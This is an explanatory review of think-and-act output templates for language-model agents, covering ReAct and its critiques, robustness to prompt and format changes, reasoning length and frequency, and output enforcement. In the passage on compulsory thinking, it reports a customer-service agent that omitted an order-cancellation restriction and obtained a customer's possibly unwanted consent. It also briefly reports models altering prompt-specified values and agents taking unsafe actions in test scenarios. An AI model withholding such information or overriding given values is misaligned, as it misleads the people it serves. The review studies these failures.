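# Think-and-act output templates for language-model agents, and whether they reduce overfitting to prompt patterns

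## What a think-and-act template is and what is claimed for it

A think-and-act template is a fixed output format for a language-model agent. The model writes its reasoning in a marked thinking block and its action in a marked action block. Software then extracts the action and executes it. An agent here is a language model that acts over several turns in an environment, such as a shopping site, a folder of source code or a text-based game. Each turn, it reads an observation and chooses an action.

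The design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method of prompting a model to alternate written thoughts, actions and observations. The obvious reason to use a template is that a program has to find the action in the model's text. Some researchers also claim that an agent trained with such a template depends less on the particular prompts it was trained on, and so copes better when something around it changes, though other developers suspect nearly the opposite.

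### The agent loop

ALFWorld, for example, is a text game set in a simulated household. The agent gets a goal, such as putting a clean plate on a countertop, and pursues it by typing commands like "go to coffeetable 1" or "take paper 2".

Each turn starts with an observation, a short text describing what the agent can now see. The agent program (the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and runs its actions, also called a scaffold or harness) builds a prompt around that observation. The ALFWorld prompt in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains the task, the number of steps so far, the two most recent observations with their actions, the current observation, and a list of the commands the game will currently accept. The model writes its output, and a parser, the code that turns this text into an executable action,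 extracts the command. The game runs the command and returns the next observation. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit, which is fifty steps in this set-up. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with observations, reasoning and actions in order.

The interface between the model and the environment consists of the prompt layout, the tool names and schemas (machine-readable descriptions of the arguments each tool takes), the output format and the parser. A lot can go wrong there even when the model knows how to do the task, such as washing a plate. If the parser finds no command, nothing reaches the game. If it finds a command that breaks one of the game's rules, such as using an object from across the room, the agent gets back only "Nothing happened", which *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as uninformative.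 A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases from real failures of planning.

Yao and colleagues define the role of reasoning formally. At step t, the model has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far, and chooses an action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An item âₜ from L is a thought. It only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and does not affect the environment or produce an observation.

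A thinking block can therefore help an agent only by influencing what the model writes afterwards. How long it can do so depends on the agent program. A ReAct thought stays in the context, whereas Tan and colleagues describe the history in their prompt as past observations and actions, apparently without old reasoning.

### One turn, written three ways

Suppose the goal is a clean plate on the countertop, and the agent has just taken plate 1 out of a cabinet. The sensible next move is to go to the sink. Here is an invented version of that turn as an action only:

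```
go to sinkbasin 1
```

The same turn in a think-and-act template, with square brackets standing in for the angle brackets of real templates:

```
[think] Plate 1 is in hand but still dirty.
It needs washing before it goes on the countertop. [/think]
[action] go to sinkbasin 1 [/action]
```

And as a function call:

```
{"name": "go_to", "arguments": {"place": "sinkbasin 1"}}
```

All three send the agent to the same sink. The bare action needs almost no parsing if the model writes nothing else, but one polite sentence before the command may break the parser. With tags, the parser keeps the text between the action tags and ignores the rest.

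The last version is a native function call if it uses the call format that the developer trained the model on and the serving software reads. The agent's builder then supplies a schema for each tool and receives a structured object, which a parser written by someone else extracts from the model's output.

Tagged templates and function calls can overlap. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a think-and-act template whose action block contains a JSON list of function calls. Templates also differ in small ways that affect parsing. Tan and colleagues label the action block "action", while Chen and colleagues label theirs "answer" and ask for a thought of one or two lines. Code that searches for one label will miss even a good move under the other.

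### What the template might be doing

People tend to talk about the template as one thing, but it bundles several jobs.

A think-and-act template makes the action easy to extract because its markers show the parser where the command begins and ends. A command that the model only mentions while reasoning therefore never reaches the game. Builders can guarantee the format by adding constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break it during generation. None of this requires reasoning, since an action block works just as well after an empty thinking block. If the template's only benefit is that the parser misses fewer commands, a more forgiving parser might achieve the same result.

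The template also gives the model text to reason in before it commits to an action. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so writing that the plate is dirty makes a trip to the sink more likely to come next. Yao and colleagues show an action-only agent that fails to account for sinkbasin 1 containing no pepper shaker and keeps issuing commands that cannot work. Their best ALFWorld run with written thoughts succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% without them. The thoughts don't need tags. The ReAct prompts were free-form text, and on ALFWorld the model determined when a thought appeared.

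Finally, a template keeps the format constant during training, a benefit that applies only to models trained on it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example outputs. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which are scored by a reward. That score often includes a format reward, which rewards following the template or penalizes breaking it, whatever the content. The hope is that if every example has the same marks in the same order, the model can learn the layout once and the rest of training can improve its performance on the task. A constant format without reasoning would serve this purpose equally well.

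Because the template does several jobs at once, its ablations (experiments that remove a component to see what it contributed) are hard to interpret. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, a separate group, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), removed the whole template from their training method, Tool Generalization Reinforcement Learning (TGRL). Scores fell, but that result alone doesn't show which of the template's jobs mattered.

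### What might change around the agent

"Robust" also has several meanings. An agent may be robust to a reworded prompt, to a different output format or set of tools, or to a new kind of task.

A prompt formulation is one wording and layout of a given set of information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) wrote four formulations for training their agents: sections separated by line breaks, the same sections in another order, sections inside XML-like tags, and a plain-language paraphrase. They call it prompt overfitting when an agent does significantly better on the formulation used in training than on another that carries the same information. The tags in their experiment are in the text the model reads, whereas a think-and-act template puts tags in the text the model writes, so findings about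 one may not apply to the other.

A tiny change of format or tools can break an agent. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes one test that changes only a key in the call format, from "args" to "arguments", and another that renames a tool. When the tool was renamed, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning tended to keep calling the old name, while the model trained with reinforcement learning used the new name in some cases.

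The interface may stay the same when an agent faces a new kind of task. Chen and colleagues trained TGRL agents only on mathematics, then tested them on other subject areas, which their paper calls "domains", such as physics, biology and business. An agent that moves from algebra to chemistry with the same code interpreter and the same tags has never had to cope with different tags.

So evidence about one of these changes is not evidence about the others. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) treats robustness to equivalent tool schemas as separate from robustness to prompt wording. Across eleven models and up to 32 versions of a schema, success ranged from complete failure to near-perfect depending on the schema alone, and the hardest version differed between model families. A good result on paraphrased prompts would not have revealed this sensitivity to the schema.

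Agent programs differ in their system prompts, tool definitions, context handling and interaction protocols, according to the *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) report. In real deployments, moving an agent from one program to another therefore changes the wording and the tools at once, so a drop in the score could have several causes.

### The claim and its opposite

Chen and colleagues state the ambitious claim most plainly. They write that their template, which separates thinking, tool calls and responses, encourages "modular, domain-invariant planning" and "narrows cross-domain generalization gaps". They propose that a dedicated place for reasoning draws out general strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts, which are useful in any subject. They also propose that a clear, fixed syntax for tool calls reduces errors when the agent moves to new material.

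Zhang and colleagues address overfitting more directly. They chose a light template and say that avoiding overly rigid formatting rules could reduce "the risk of overfitting to specific prompt patterns". They also check the format during training to push the model to reason before it calls a tool, and suggest that this may help on unfamiliar inputs. They present both benefits only as possibilities, which is appropriate.

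Chen and colleagues argue for consistency, while Zhang and colleagues argue for letting the model reason however it likes between fixed tags. Zhang and colleagues' training still rewards an output only if both sets of tags are present and the call is exactly right.

A fixed template could also have the opposite effect, by becoming a pattern that the model overfits to. The Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's open models, writes in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that training with a single template for tool use "often leads to overfitting to specific output structures" and makes a model less robust to formats it has not met. The team therefore trained on calls in JSON, XML, Python and TypeScript styles, among others, so that the model would learn to use tools in whatever format the prompt asked for. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report likewise links its model's steady performance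 across agent programs to varied tool schemas and interaction formats in training.

Chen and colleagues and the Qwen team could both be right, the former about new subjects and the latter about new formats. A fixed template could help an agent carry its planning from mathematics to biology and still leave it unable to cope when "args" becomes "arguments". The conflict with Zhang and colleagues is sharper, because "prompt patterns" are exactly what a single template might teach. Even so, much depends on what the tester changes. An agent trained on particular output tags still has a familiar format to follow if only the prompt's wording changes, but the same training may become a handicap if the tags change.

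### A higher level is not a smaller gap

These claims are all about the difference between two scores, and readers can easily mistake a good score for a small difference. The numbers below are made up.

| Invented agent | Score on the training prompt | Score on a new prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a template | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| With a template | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| With a template, if it reduced overfitting | 85 | 70 | 15 |

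The agent in the middle row scores ten points higher than the one above it on both prompts, but it loses just as many points when the prompt changes. The template has made this agent better without making it less dependent on its training prompt. The scores on the new prompt alone, 60 against 50, could be mistaken for evidence that templates make agents robust. As a share of the starting score, the loss does shrink a little, from 37.5% to 33%, so testers should state which measure they use. Supporting the claim about overfitting would take a result like the one in the bottom row. A small gap is not enough on its own, because an agent that scores 40 on both prompts has no gap but performs poorly.

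*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports tests on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, with interface disturbances such as typos, reordered tools and near-duplicate tools. Standard post-training of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, narrowed the gap between scores with and without these disturbances only from 10.2 points to 8.4.

Much of the evidence offered for templates measures only how well a model scores with the prompt unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement to reason in the set format, their 7-billion-parameter model lost about three points on BFCL. This is a reason to keep the requirement for tasks that resemble BFCL, but it doesn't show how far either version's score would fall if someone rewrote the prompt.

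## Deciding whether the agent should reason in writing before it acts

Before choosing tags, a builder has to decide whether the agent should write down its reasoning. Written reasoning uses tokens and time on every turn, which adds up over a fifty-step game. The usual argument for it goes back to the ReAct experiments, which are now four years old. The best-known argument against it comes from a group at Arizona State University that reran two of those experiments on newer models and got very different results.

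### What thoughts added in the original experiments

ReAct lets an agent write thoughts as well as actions. Yao and colleagues note that because the possible thoughts are unlimited, an agent can hardly learn from scratch which ones are useful. They therefore used a model that already had a strong command of language, Google's PaLM-540B, without changing its weights. They prompted it with a few complete trajectories in which human annotators had written their thoughts alongside their actions, and the model continued in the same style.

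In question answering, there was a thought before every action. ALFWorld games can take more than fifty steps, so thoughts were sparse there. The annotators wrote one only where it helped to split up the goal, note that a subgoal was complete, pick the next subgoal, or guess where an object was (a desk lamp is probably on a desk).

Yao and colleagues created an action-only baseline by deleting the thoughts from the same examples. They created a chain-of-thought baseline by keeping the reasoning and deleting the actions and observations, so the model had to answer from memory. HotpotQA questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The agents with actions could search for a page, look up a string on it and submit an answer.

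| Prompt for PaLM-540B | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Action only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination | 35.1 | 64.6 |

Adding written thoughts to an agent that only acted raised its score by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. On HotpotQA, the ReAct agent still did slightly worse than the same model answering the question directly. The best scores came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over many chains of thought. On HotpotQA, it worked better to start with ReAct and fall back on the vote if seven steps produced no answer. On FEVER, it worked better to start with the vote and switch to ReAct if fewer than half the chains agreed on an answer.

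The evidence for thoughts is much stronger on the longer tasks. On ALFWorld, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without them. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, thoughts raised success from 30.1% to 40.0%.

The gains of 34 and 10 points on these two benchmarks in the paper's abstract are over imitation learning and reinforcement learning, not over action-only prompting. On ALFWorld the baseline is BUTLER, an agent that learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type and reached 37%. Action-only prompting already beat BUTLER by eight points, so thoughts account for 26 of the 34. On WebShop action-only prompting roughly matched the trained agents, so nearly all of the gain came from adding thoughts.

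The content of the thoughts also mattered, at least for PaLM. Yao and colleagues tested a version in which thoughts only restated the situation and what remained to be done, without breaking down the goal or guessing where things might be. Average success on ALFWorld was 48% with this version, compared with 57% with the full thoughts.

These results come from PaLM, which Google has since retired, and the benefit depended on model size. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning, it was the best of the four.

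### How the ReAct agent failed

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones from each of two methods, ReAct and chain of thought. Hallucinated facts or reasoning explained 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors explained 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Searches that returned nothing useful explained 23% of ReAct's failures.

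The difference in hallucination may be due entirely to the search tool, because the chain-of-thought model had no access to Wikipedia. The hand-labelled sample didn't include the action-only agent, which had the same tool, so it doesn't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of search.

The reasoning errors are more relevant to template design. Both methods got roughly 70% of the questions wrong, so these shares imply that reasoning errors spoiled about a third of all ReAct's answers and about a ninth of the other method's. In one frequent pattern, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues, who proposed the ReAct format, suspect that always choosing the most probable next token contributed to this repetition. But they also blame the alternation of thought, action and observation, writing that "such a structural constraint also reduces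 its flexibility in formulating reasoning steps".

### What "robust to prompt selections" meant

Yao and colleagues also describe ReAct as robust to the selection of prompts, which sounds close to the claim about overfitting, but they varied only which example trajectories a prompt showed and in what order. They annotated three trajectories for each ALFWorld task type and made six prompts, one from each ordered pair. The layout, style of the thoughts, task type and command names stayed the same across these prompts.

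Across the six prompts, ReAct's overall success ranged from 48% to 71%. Its worst prompt still beat the best action-only prompt, and its relative gains in the six matched comparisons ranged from 33% to 90%. This is decent evidence that thoughts helped PaLM whichever examples the annotators picked. But the score doesn't look stable, because a 23-point range is large for a change that only swaps or reorders examples of the same task. The experiment also doesn't measure prompt overfitting, since nobody reworded the prompt or changed its layout.

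### The Arizona State critique

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) made much larger changes to the ALFWorld examples in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. The extended version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop and, more importantly, an action-only baseline.

In one variation, they gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single plan at the start. They then made a vaguer version of the plan that referred only to "the object" and "the desired location". A placebo version replaced the thoughts with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. In two more, the examples showed failed actions instead of helpful guidance, either with or without an explanation of the failure.

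The remaining changes vary how closely the examples resemble the task. The group replaced 36 object and place names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names. They changed the goal location and added pointless repeated actions. They showed only the shortest solutions. Finally, they took one or both examples from a different task type, or showed six examples, one of each type.

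The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, in percent. The two GPT-3.5 models were run on 134 games per prompt, and the other two on 60 to save money.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| One plan at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| One vague plan at the start | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
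| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| New goal location, futile actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solutions only | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one per task type | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
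| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. They describe the model as retrieving an approximate match from its prompt.

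### What the critique refutes

Thoughts don't have to alternate with actions. A single plan at the start beat ReAct on all three GPT models, and the small loss on Claude is within the noise. With 60 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, though the paper's published intervals are closer to ten. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that planning everything in advance works in ALFWorld because the household doesn't change by itself.

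An agent that writes a plan first is still reasoning in writing, so the more relevant comparison for a builder is between planning first and not reasoning at all. Planning first did better on three of the four models, by 12 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 18 on GPT-3.5-Instruct and 7 on Claude. The exception was GPT-4, which succeeded in 70% of games when it only acted and in 27% with ReAct, a gap far too large to be chance. A stronger model therefore does not necessarily benefit from ReAct prompting.

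The group overstates its claim that the content of the thoughts matters little. Placebo thoughts did about as well as real ones on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but they cut success from 56.6% to 30% on Claude and by almost ten percentage points on GPT-3.5-Instruct. Poorer thoughts also did worse with PaLM.

The synonym results are equally uneven. The swaps ruined GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance and badly hurt GPT-4's, while GPT-3.5-Instruct lost three points. Bhambri and colleagues call the effect on Claude severe, which overstates a drop of less than seven points. Some of the swaps also change the meaning, such as "notebook" for "book" and "flowerpot" for "vase". Because the game kept the old names, a model that copied a name from its examples would have issued a command the game couldn't accept. This is still brittleness, since a competent agent should use the names the game gives it.

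The collapse in success when both examples come from another task type is the most consistent finding and the hardest to interpret. The prompt opens with one line about interacting with a household, so the agent has to learn the game's commands mainly from the examples that follow. Verma and colleagues gave agents with "put" tasks two examples of "examine" tasks, in which the agent looks at an object under a lamp, so the agents may never have seen how to phrase a "put" command. Missing syntax can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate on "put" tasks fell from 18% to 0% with examples of heating food, which do involve placing objects. When the task was to put down two objects and the examples showed only one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

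The study's main gap is that it never tested the action-only agent with the altered examples, so it is unclear whether thoughts made the agents more sensitive to the change, less sensitive, or neither. The plan-first prompt's score on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type, so that prompt was brittle too. The results therefore look like a warning about prompting with two closely matched examples, with or without thoughts. They are also evidence against the idea that writing thoughts is enough to protect an agent from such changes.

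Some of the remaining results are weak evidence about reasoning. On WebShop, every model scored 8% or less with every prompt, whereas PaLM had scored 40% with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the shopping requests, which they chose at random, no longer resembled the example. Whatever the cause, scores that low leave no room for large differences between prompts. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt, partly because it put justifications before its actions and the parser rejected them. The group deliberately didn't give it a better parser, to treat all models alike, so the zero partly reflects the interface rather than the effect of reasoning.

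They also report that 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts and about 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's led directly to an invalid action. Blaming the thoughts for this would require knowing how often each model takes an invalid action without writing a thought first.

### Models that already reason

All of these models are now old. Many current models have learned to reason before they answer, usually in a separate part of the output that their developers call thinking. A builder in 2026 therefore has to decide whether to turn on this native thinking, and then whether to also require another thinking block.

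Native thinking seems to help a little with difficult tool use. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks with an average of seven kinds of constraint each, such as a limit on the number of tool calls. Their strictest score counts a task only if the model solves it without breaking a constraint. With thinking on, seven of the nine models scored higher, but the largest gain was 4.8 points (for Seed-2.0-Pro, from 10.0% to 14.8%) and some gains were well under a point. Claude Opus 4.6 slipped from 15.5% to 14.8%, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 10.7% to 7.7%. Ye and colleagues attribute both drops to overthinking, in which the models sometimes changed values that the prompt had specified and then damaged correct ones while trying to fix the mistake.

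Forcing agents to write extra thoughts has a worse record. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated user and edit a database, with agents that also had to call a "think" tool before every step. The tool only adds a private note to the agent's context, so it functions much like a thinking block. The table shows the change in average success rate, in percentage points, when thinking became compulsory.

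| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4 | −8.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −7.8 | +8.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | −5.2 | −8.7 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −7.5 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.9 | −4.7 | −1.1 |

Success fell in ten of the fifteen cases. Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop to agents disclosing less to the user. In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent without the tool warned that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided against it. The agent with the tool wrote a private note, left the restriction out of its reply, and got the customer's consent to a cancellation they might not have wanted. Reminding agents in the prompt to disclose such information recovered much of the loss, so writing thoughts wasn't harmful in itself.

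Results on choosing tools are similarly mixed. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a reasoning step before each search for tools raised one measure of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's selections from 0.316 to 0.331 and lowered another from 0.531 to 0.496. Switching on native thinking in three general-purpose models didn't improve their overall selection.

Written reasoning has also clearly helped in some cases, particularly in investigative work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares ReAct with action-only prompting for analysing security incidents. With ReAct, GPT-4o scored between 15 and 28 points higher on each of four reported measures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better. Neither model has the built-in reasoning of later ones, so a prompt that asks for thoughts adds reasoning they would otherwise lack. That may explain why their results differ from GPT-5's in customer service, although the tasks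 differ too much to be sure.

These comparisons depend on the action-only agent not reasoning in writing, which can be hard to ensure. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models still reason visibly when strictly instructed to give only the answer, and do so more as questions become more open-ended. On open-ended tasks, complying with the instruction also lowered accuracy somewhat. If the action-only baseline reasons in its output, written reasoning will look less useful than it is. Testers should therefore read the baseline's outputs, or at least count their tokens.

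### How much to write, and how often

How much the agent reasons before acting also matters. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) varied the length of the reasoning before a single function call, using 200 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, each offering two to four functions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct chose the right function and filled it in correctly 44% of the time with no reasoning, 64% with up to 32 tokens, and 25% with up to 256. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.5%, 82.5%, and 18% under the same three conditions.

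The types of error may explain these results. Without reasoning, the smaller model picked the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of tasks. With 32 tokens of reasoning, this error almost disappeared, because a sentence or so was enough to name the right function before writing the call. With 256 tokens, the model picked the wrong function in 28% of tasks and invented a function that wasn't on the list in another 18%. For example, after long reasoning about the weather, it called a function for photosynthesis.

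Qi then replaced the free reasoning with a short template that had to begin with the name of a function and its key arguments. Accuracy matched the 32-token version on both models, and the invented functions disappeared. This may be the most useful result here for a builder, because the template limits the thinking block to one narrow task.

These results don't establish 32 tokens as the best limit in general, because the models are small and lack native reasoning, and each task needs one call. The Qwen models also never stopped before the limit when they had 256 tokens, so they may have kept generating text after their reasoning was complete. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped on its own, declined from its peak but stayed above its no-reasoning score.

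In long tasks, the frequency of reasoning matters as well as its length. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write a plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. They tested it on Crafter, a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft, and on a search through a graph the agent could only partly see. In both, planning at intermediate intervals worked best. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most, apparently because each new plan undid some of the last one. Tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and another text game showed the same general pattern.

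Paglieri and colleagues present ReAct as the strategy of always planning, which is accurate for its question answering but not for ALFWorld, where the thoughts were sparse. Their result therefore supports Yao and colleagues' approach to long games and counts against templates that require a filled thinking block on every turn. Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never, so Paglieri's group had to train them to choose.

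Long reasoning is also associated with failure in ordinary agent runs. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) analyses 3,908 trajectories and finds a strong correlation between failure and a tendency to reason about the environment instead of interacting with it, especially in reasoning models. Hard tasks could produce both the long reasoning and the failure, so the correlation alone doesn't show that cutting the reasoning would help.

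### When the tokens are worth it

Paglieri and colleagues offer a way to think about the decision. Let V(cₜ, p) be the reward an agent can expect from context cₜ onwards if it follows plan p. The benefit of writing a new plan pₜ in place of the old plan pₜ₋₁ is

A = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

and the cost is

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The last term represents the instability caused by replacing plans too often, and it grows when the plans are poor. An agent should plan when A is greater than C. Nobody can compute A exactly in a real deployment, but the formula is still a rough guide to where to use tokens. The benefit is likely to be large at the start of a task, after a surprise, or when a subgoal is complete, and close to zero when the next step is obvious.

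*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested thinking in a system with several agents, where an orchestrator divides up the work and sub-agents carry out the pieces. Thinking in the orchestrator gave the largest and most consistent gains. Thinking only in the sub-agents gave little or no gain and sometimes made the results worse.

Even when written reasoning clearly improves results, the builder should weigh the gain against its cost. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), an agent solved 57.5% of abstract puzzles within two attempts when it had a scratchpad for thoughts, and 51.75% when it didn't. Removing the scratchpad cut the cost by 32%, so including it made each run about 47% more expensive. That could be worthwhile if a failed task takes up an hour of someone's time, but not if the agent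 can simply try again. The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain came from having a separate place for thoughts or just from generating more tokens. If it came from the extra tokens, the agent needs a larger token budget rather than a template.

Requiring a written thought can also reduce unsafe actions, which success rates don't measure. *AURA-Eval* (2026) put agents in 150 risky situations and removed the requirement to write a thought, while keeping everything up to that point the same. Unsafe actions became more common in all four models tested. The increase was 0.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about one scenario), 4.7 points for GPT-5.4, and 10.7 points for the model with the largest increase. The researchers kept the thoughts in their main test mostly because they needed them to assess whether an agent had noticed the risk before acting.

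For a current model with native thinking, a sensible default is to leave it on for long or investigative tasks and require a second thinking block only if a test on the builder's own tasks shows a gain. For a small model that makes single function calls, a line naming the function and its arguments is a better starting point than open-ended reasoning. In either case, the builder should also test an action-only version with the same examples and tools, and record token use as well as successes.

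## Choosing the format of the output and how strictly to enforce it

The agent program has to find the action in the model's output. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether strict output formats make models reason worse. The effect seems to depend less on the format than on whether the model can finish reasoning before it has to choose an action.

### One action in five formats

A command like "go to sinkbasin 1" is easy to write in any format. Text with quotation marks and backslashes is harder. Suppose an agent is working on a folder of code and wants to search it for `path = "C:\temp"`. Here is that invented turn in labelled lines, the style people associate with ReAct:

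```
Thought: The Windows path may be fixed in the code.
Action: search path = "C:\temp"
```

In XML-style tags, again with square brackets in place of angle brackets:

```
[think] The Windows path may be fixed in the code. [/think]
[action] search path = "C:\temp" [/action]
```

As a JSON object with a reasoning field:

```
{"reasoning": "The Windows path may be fixed in the code.",
 "action": "search",
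 "text": "path = \"C:\\temp\""}
```

As a native function call, with any reasoning elsewhere in the output:

```
{"name": "search", "arguments": {"text": "path = \"C:\\temp\""}}
```

And as executable code, an approach known as CodeAct:

```
# The Windows path may be fixed in the code.
search(r'path = "C:\temp"')
```

| Format | Extra tokens | Escaping | Typical parsing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
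| Labelled lines | Two short labels | None | No mark shows where a long action ends |
| XML-style tags | Two tags per block | Only if the text contains a closing tag | A missing closing tag |
| JSON with reasoning | Field names, quotation marks, braces | In the action and the reasoning | One wrong character can spoil the whole object |
| Native function call | The call, plus tool schemas in the prompt | Usually in the arguments | Serving software that expects another model's format |
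| Code | Few for one action, and one script can replace several calls | Python's rules for strings | Syntax errors, or a crash halfway through |

Escaping errors can be silent. Inside a JSON string, every quotation mark or backslash needs a backslash before it. The parser rejects the object if a quotation mark is unescaped, but if the model doesn't double the backslash when searching for the literal text `\t`, the parser reads `\t` as a tab and the agent searches for the wrong text with no error.

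Models have been bad at escaping strings in JSON. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could place deliberately awkward strings in a JSON field. GPT-4o succeeded 37% of the time and Qwen-2.5 7B 11%. On complicated schemas without those strings, GPT-4o succeeded 84% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a builder whose agent edits code or writes shell commands should still test escaping separately.

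The effect of output format on token costs varies by model. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.30 per thousand questions with JSON or XML and $0.20 with plain text, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash cost about the same with all three.

Writing actions as code can save turns, since one script can search twenty files in a loop. But the agent program then has to run model-written code in isolation and handle scripts that fail partway through their actions.

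### Asking, retrying and constraining

The weakest form of enforcement is an instruction in the prompt. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), six open-weight models produced valid JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX 56% of the time with just a prompt instruction and 92% of the time with constrained decoding.

A program can also check each output and ask again if it's malformed. When failures are rare, retries work better than JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* suggests. The case study, which promotes a vendor of constrained-decoding software, calls them expensive, slow and unreliable. If 2% of an agent's outputs fail independently, 64% of fifty-step runs will contain at least one failure, but allowing one retry per step reduces this to about 2%. Retries help much less if the model fails for the same reason every time, for example because it doesn't know how to escape a backslash.

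Constrained decoding prevents the error during generation. The software converts the required format into a grammar and keeps track of the current position in it. Suppose the model has started a function call and is about to write the tool's name. The agent has three tools, and for simplicity each name is one token:

| Next token | Model's probability | In the grammar? | Probability after masking |
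|---|---|---|---|
| go_to | 0.45 | Yes | 0.60 |
| walk_to | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| take | 0.15 | Yes | 0.20 |
| clean | 0.15 | Yes | 0.20 |

The software sets the probability of "walk_to" to zero because no such tool exists. It then divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.75, so that they add to one again. It picks a token, moves to the next position in the grammar and repeats.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

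P_C(sₜ) = P(sₜ) · 1[sₜ is allowed] / Zₜ

where every probability depends on the text so far, and Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. For a complete valid output y, the steps multiply to

P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

Each Z is at most 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constraining the answer can't reduce expected accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer.

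The formula implies that if a test credits only valid outputs, masking can't lower the expected score, apart from software faults. When a test does show a loss, a likely reason is that it credited the unconstrained model for answers outside the grammar. Lee and colleagues, for example, searched malformed outputs for an answer before marking them wrong. An agent benefits from such answers only if its deployed parser can also extract them.

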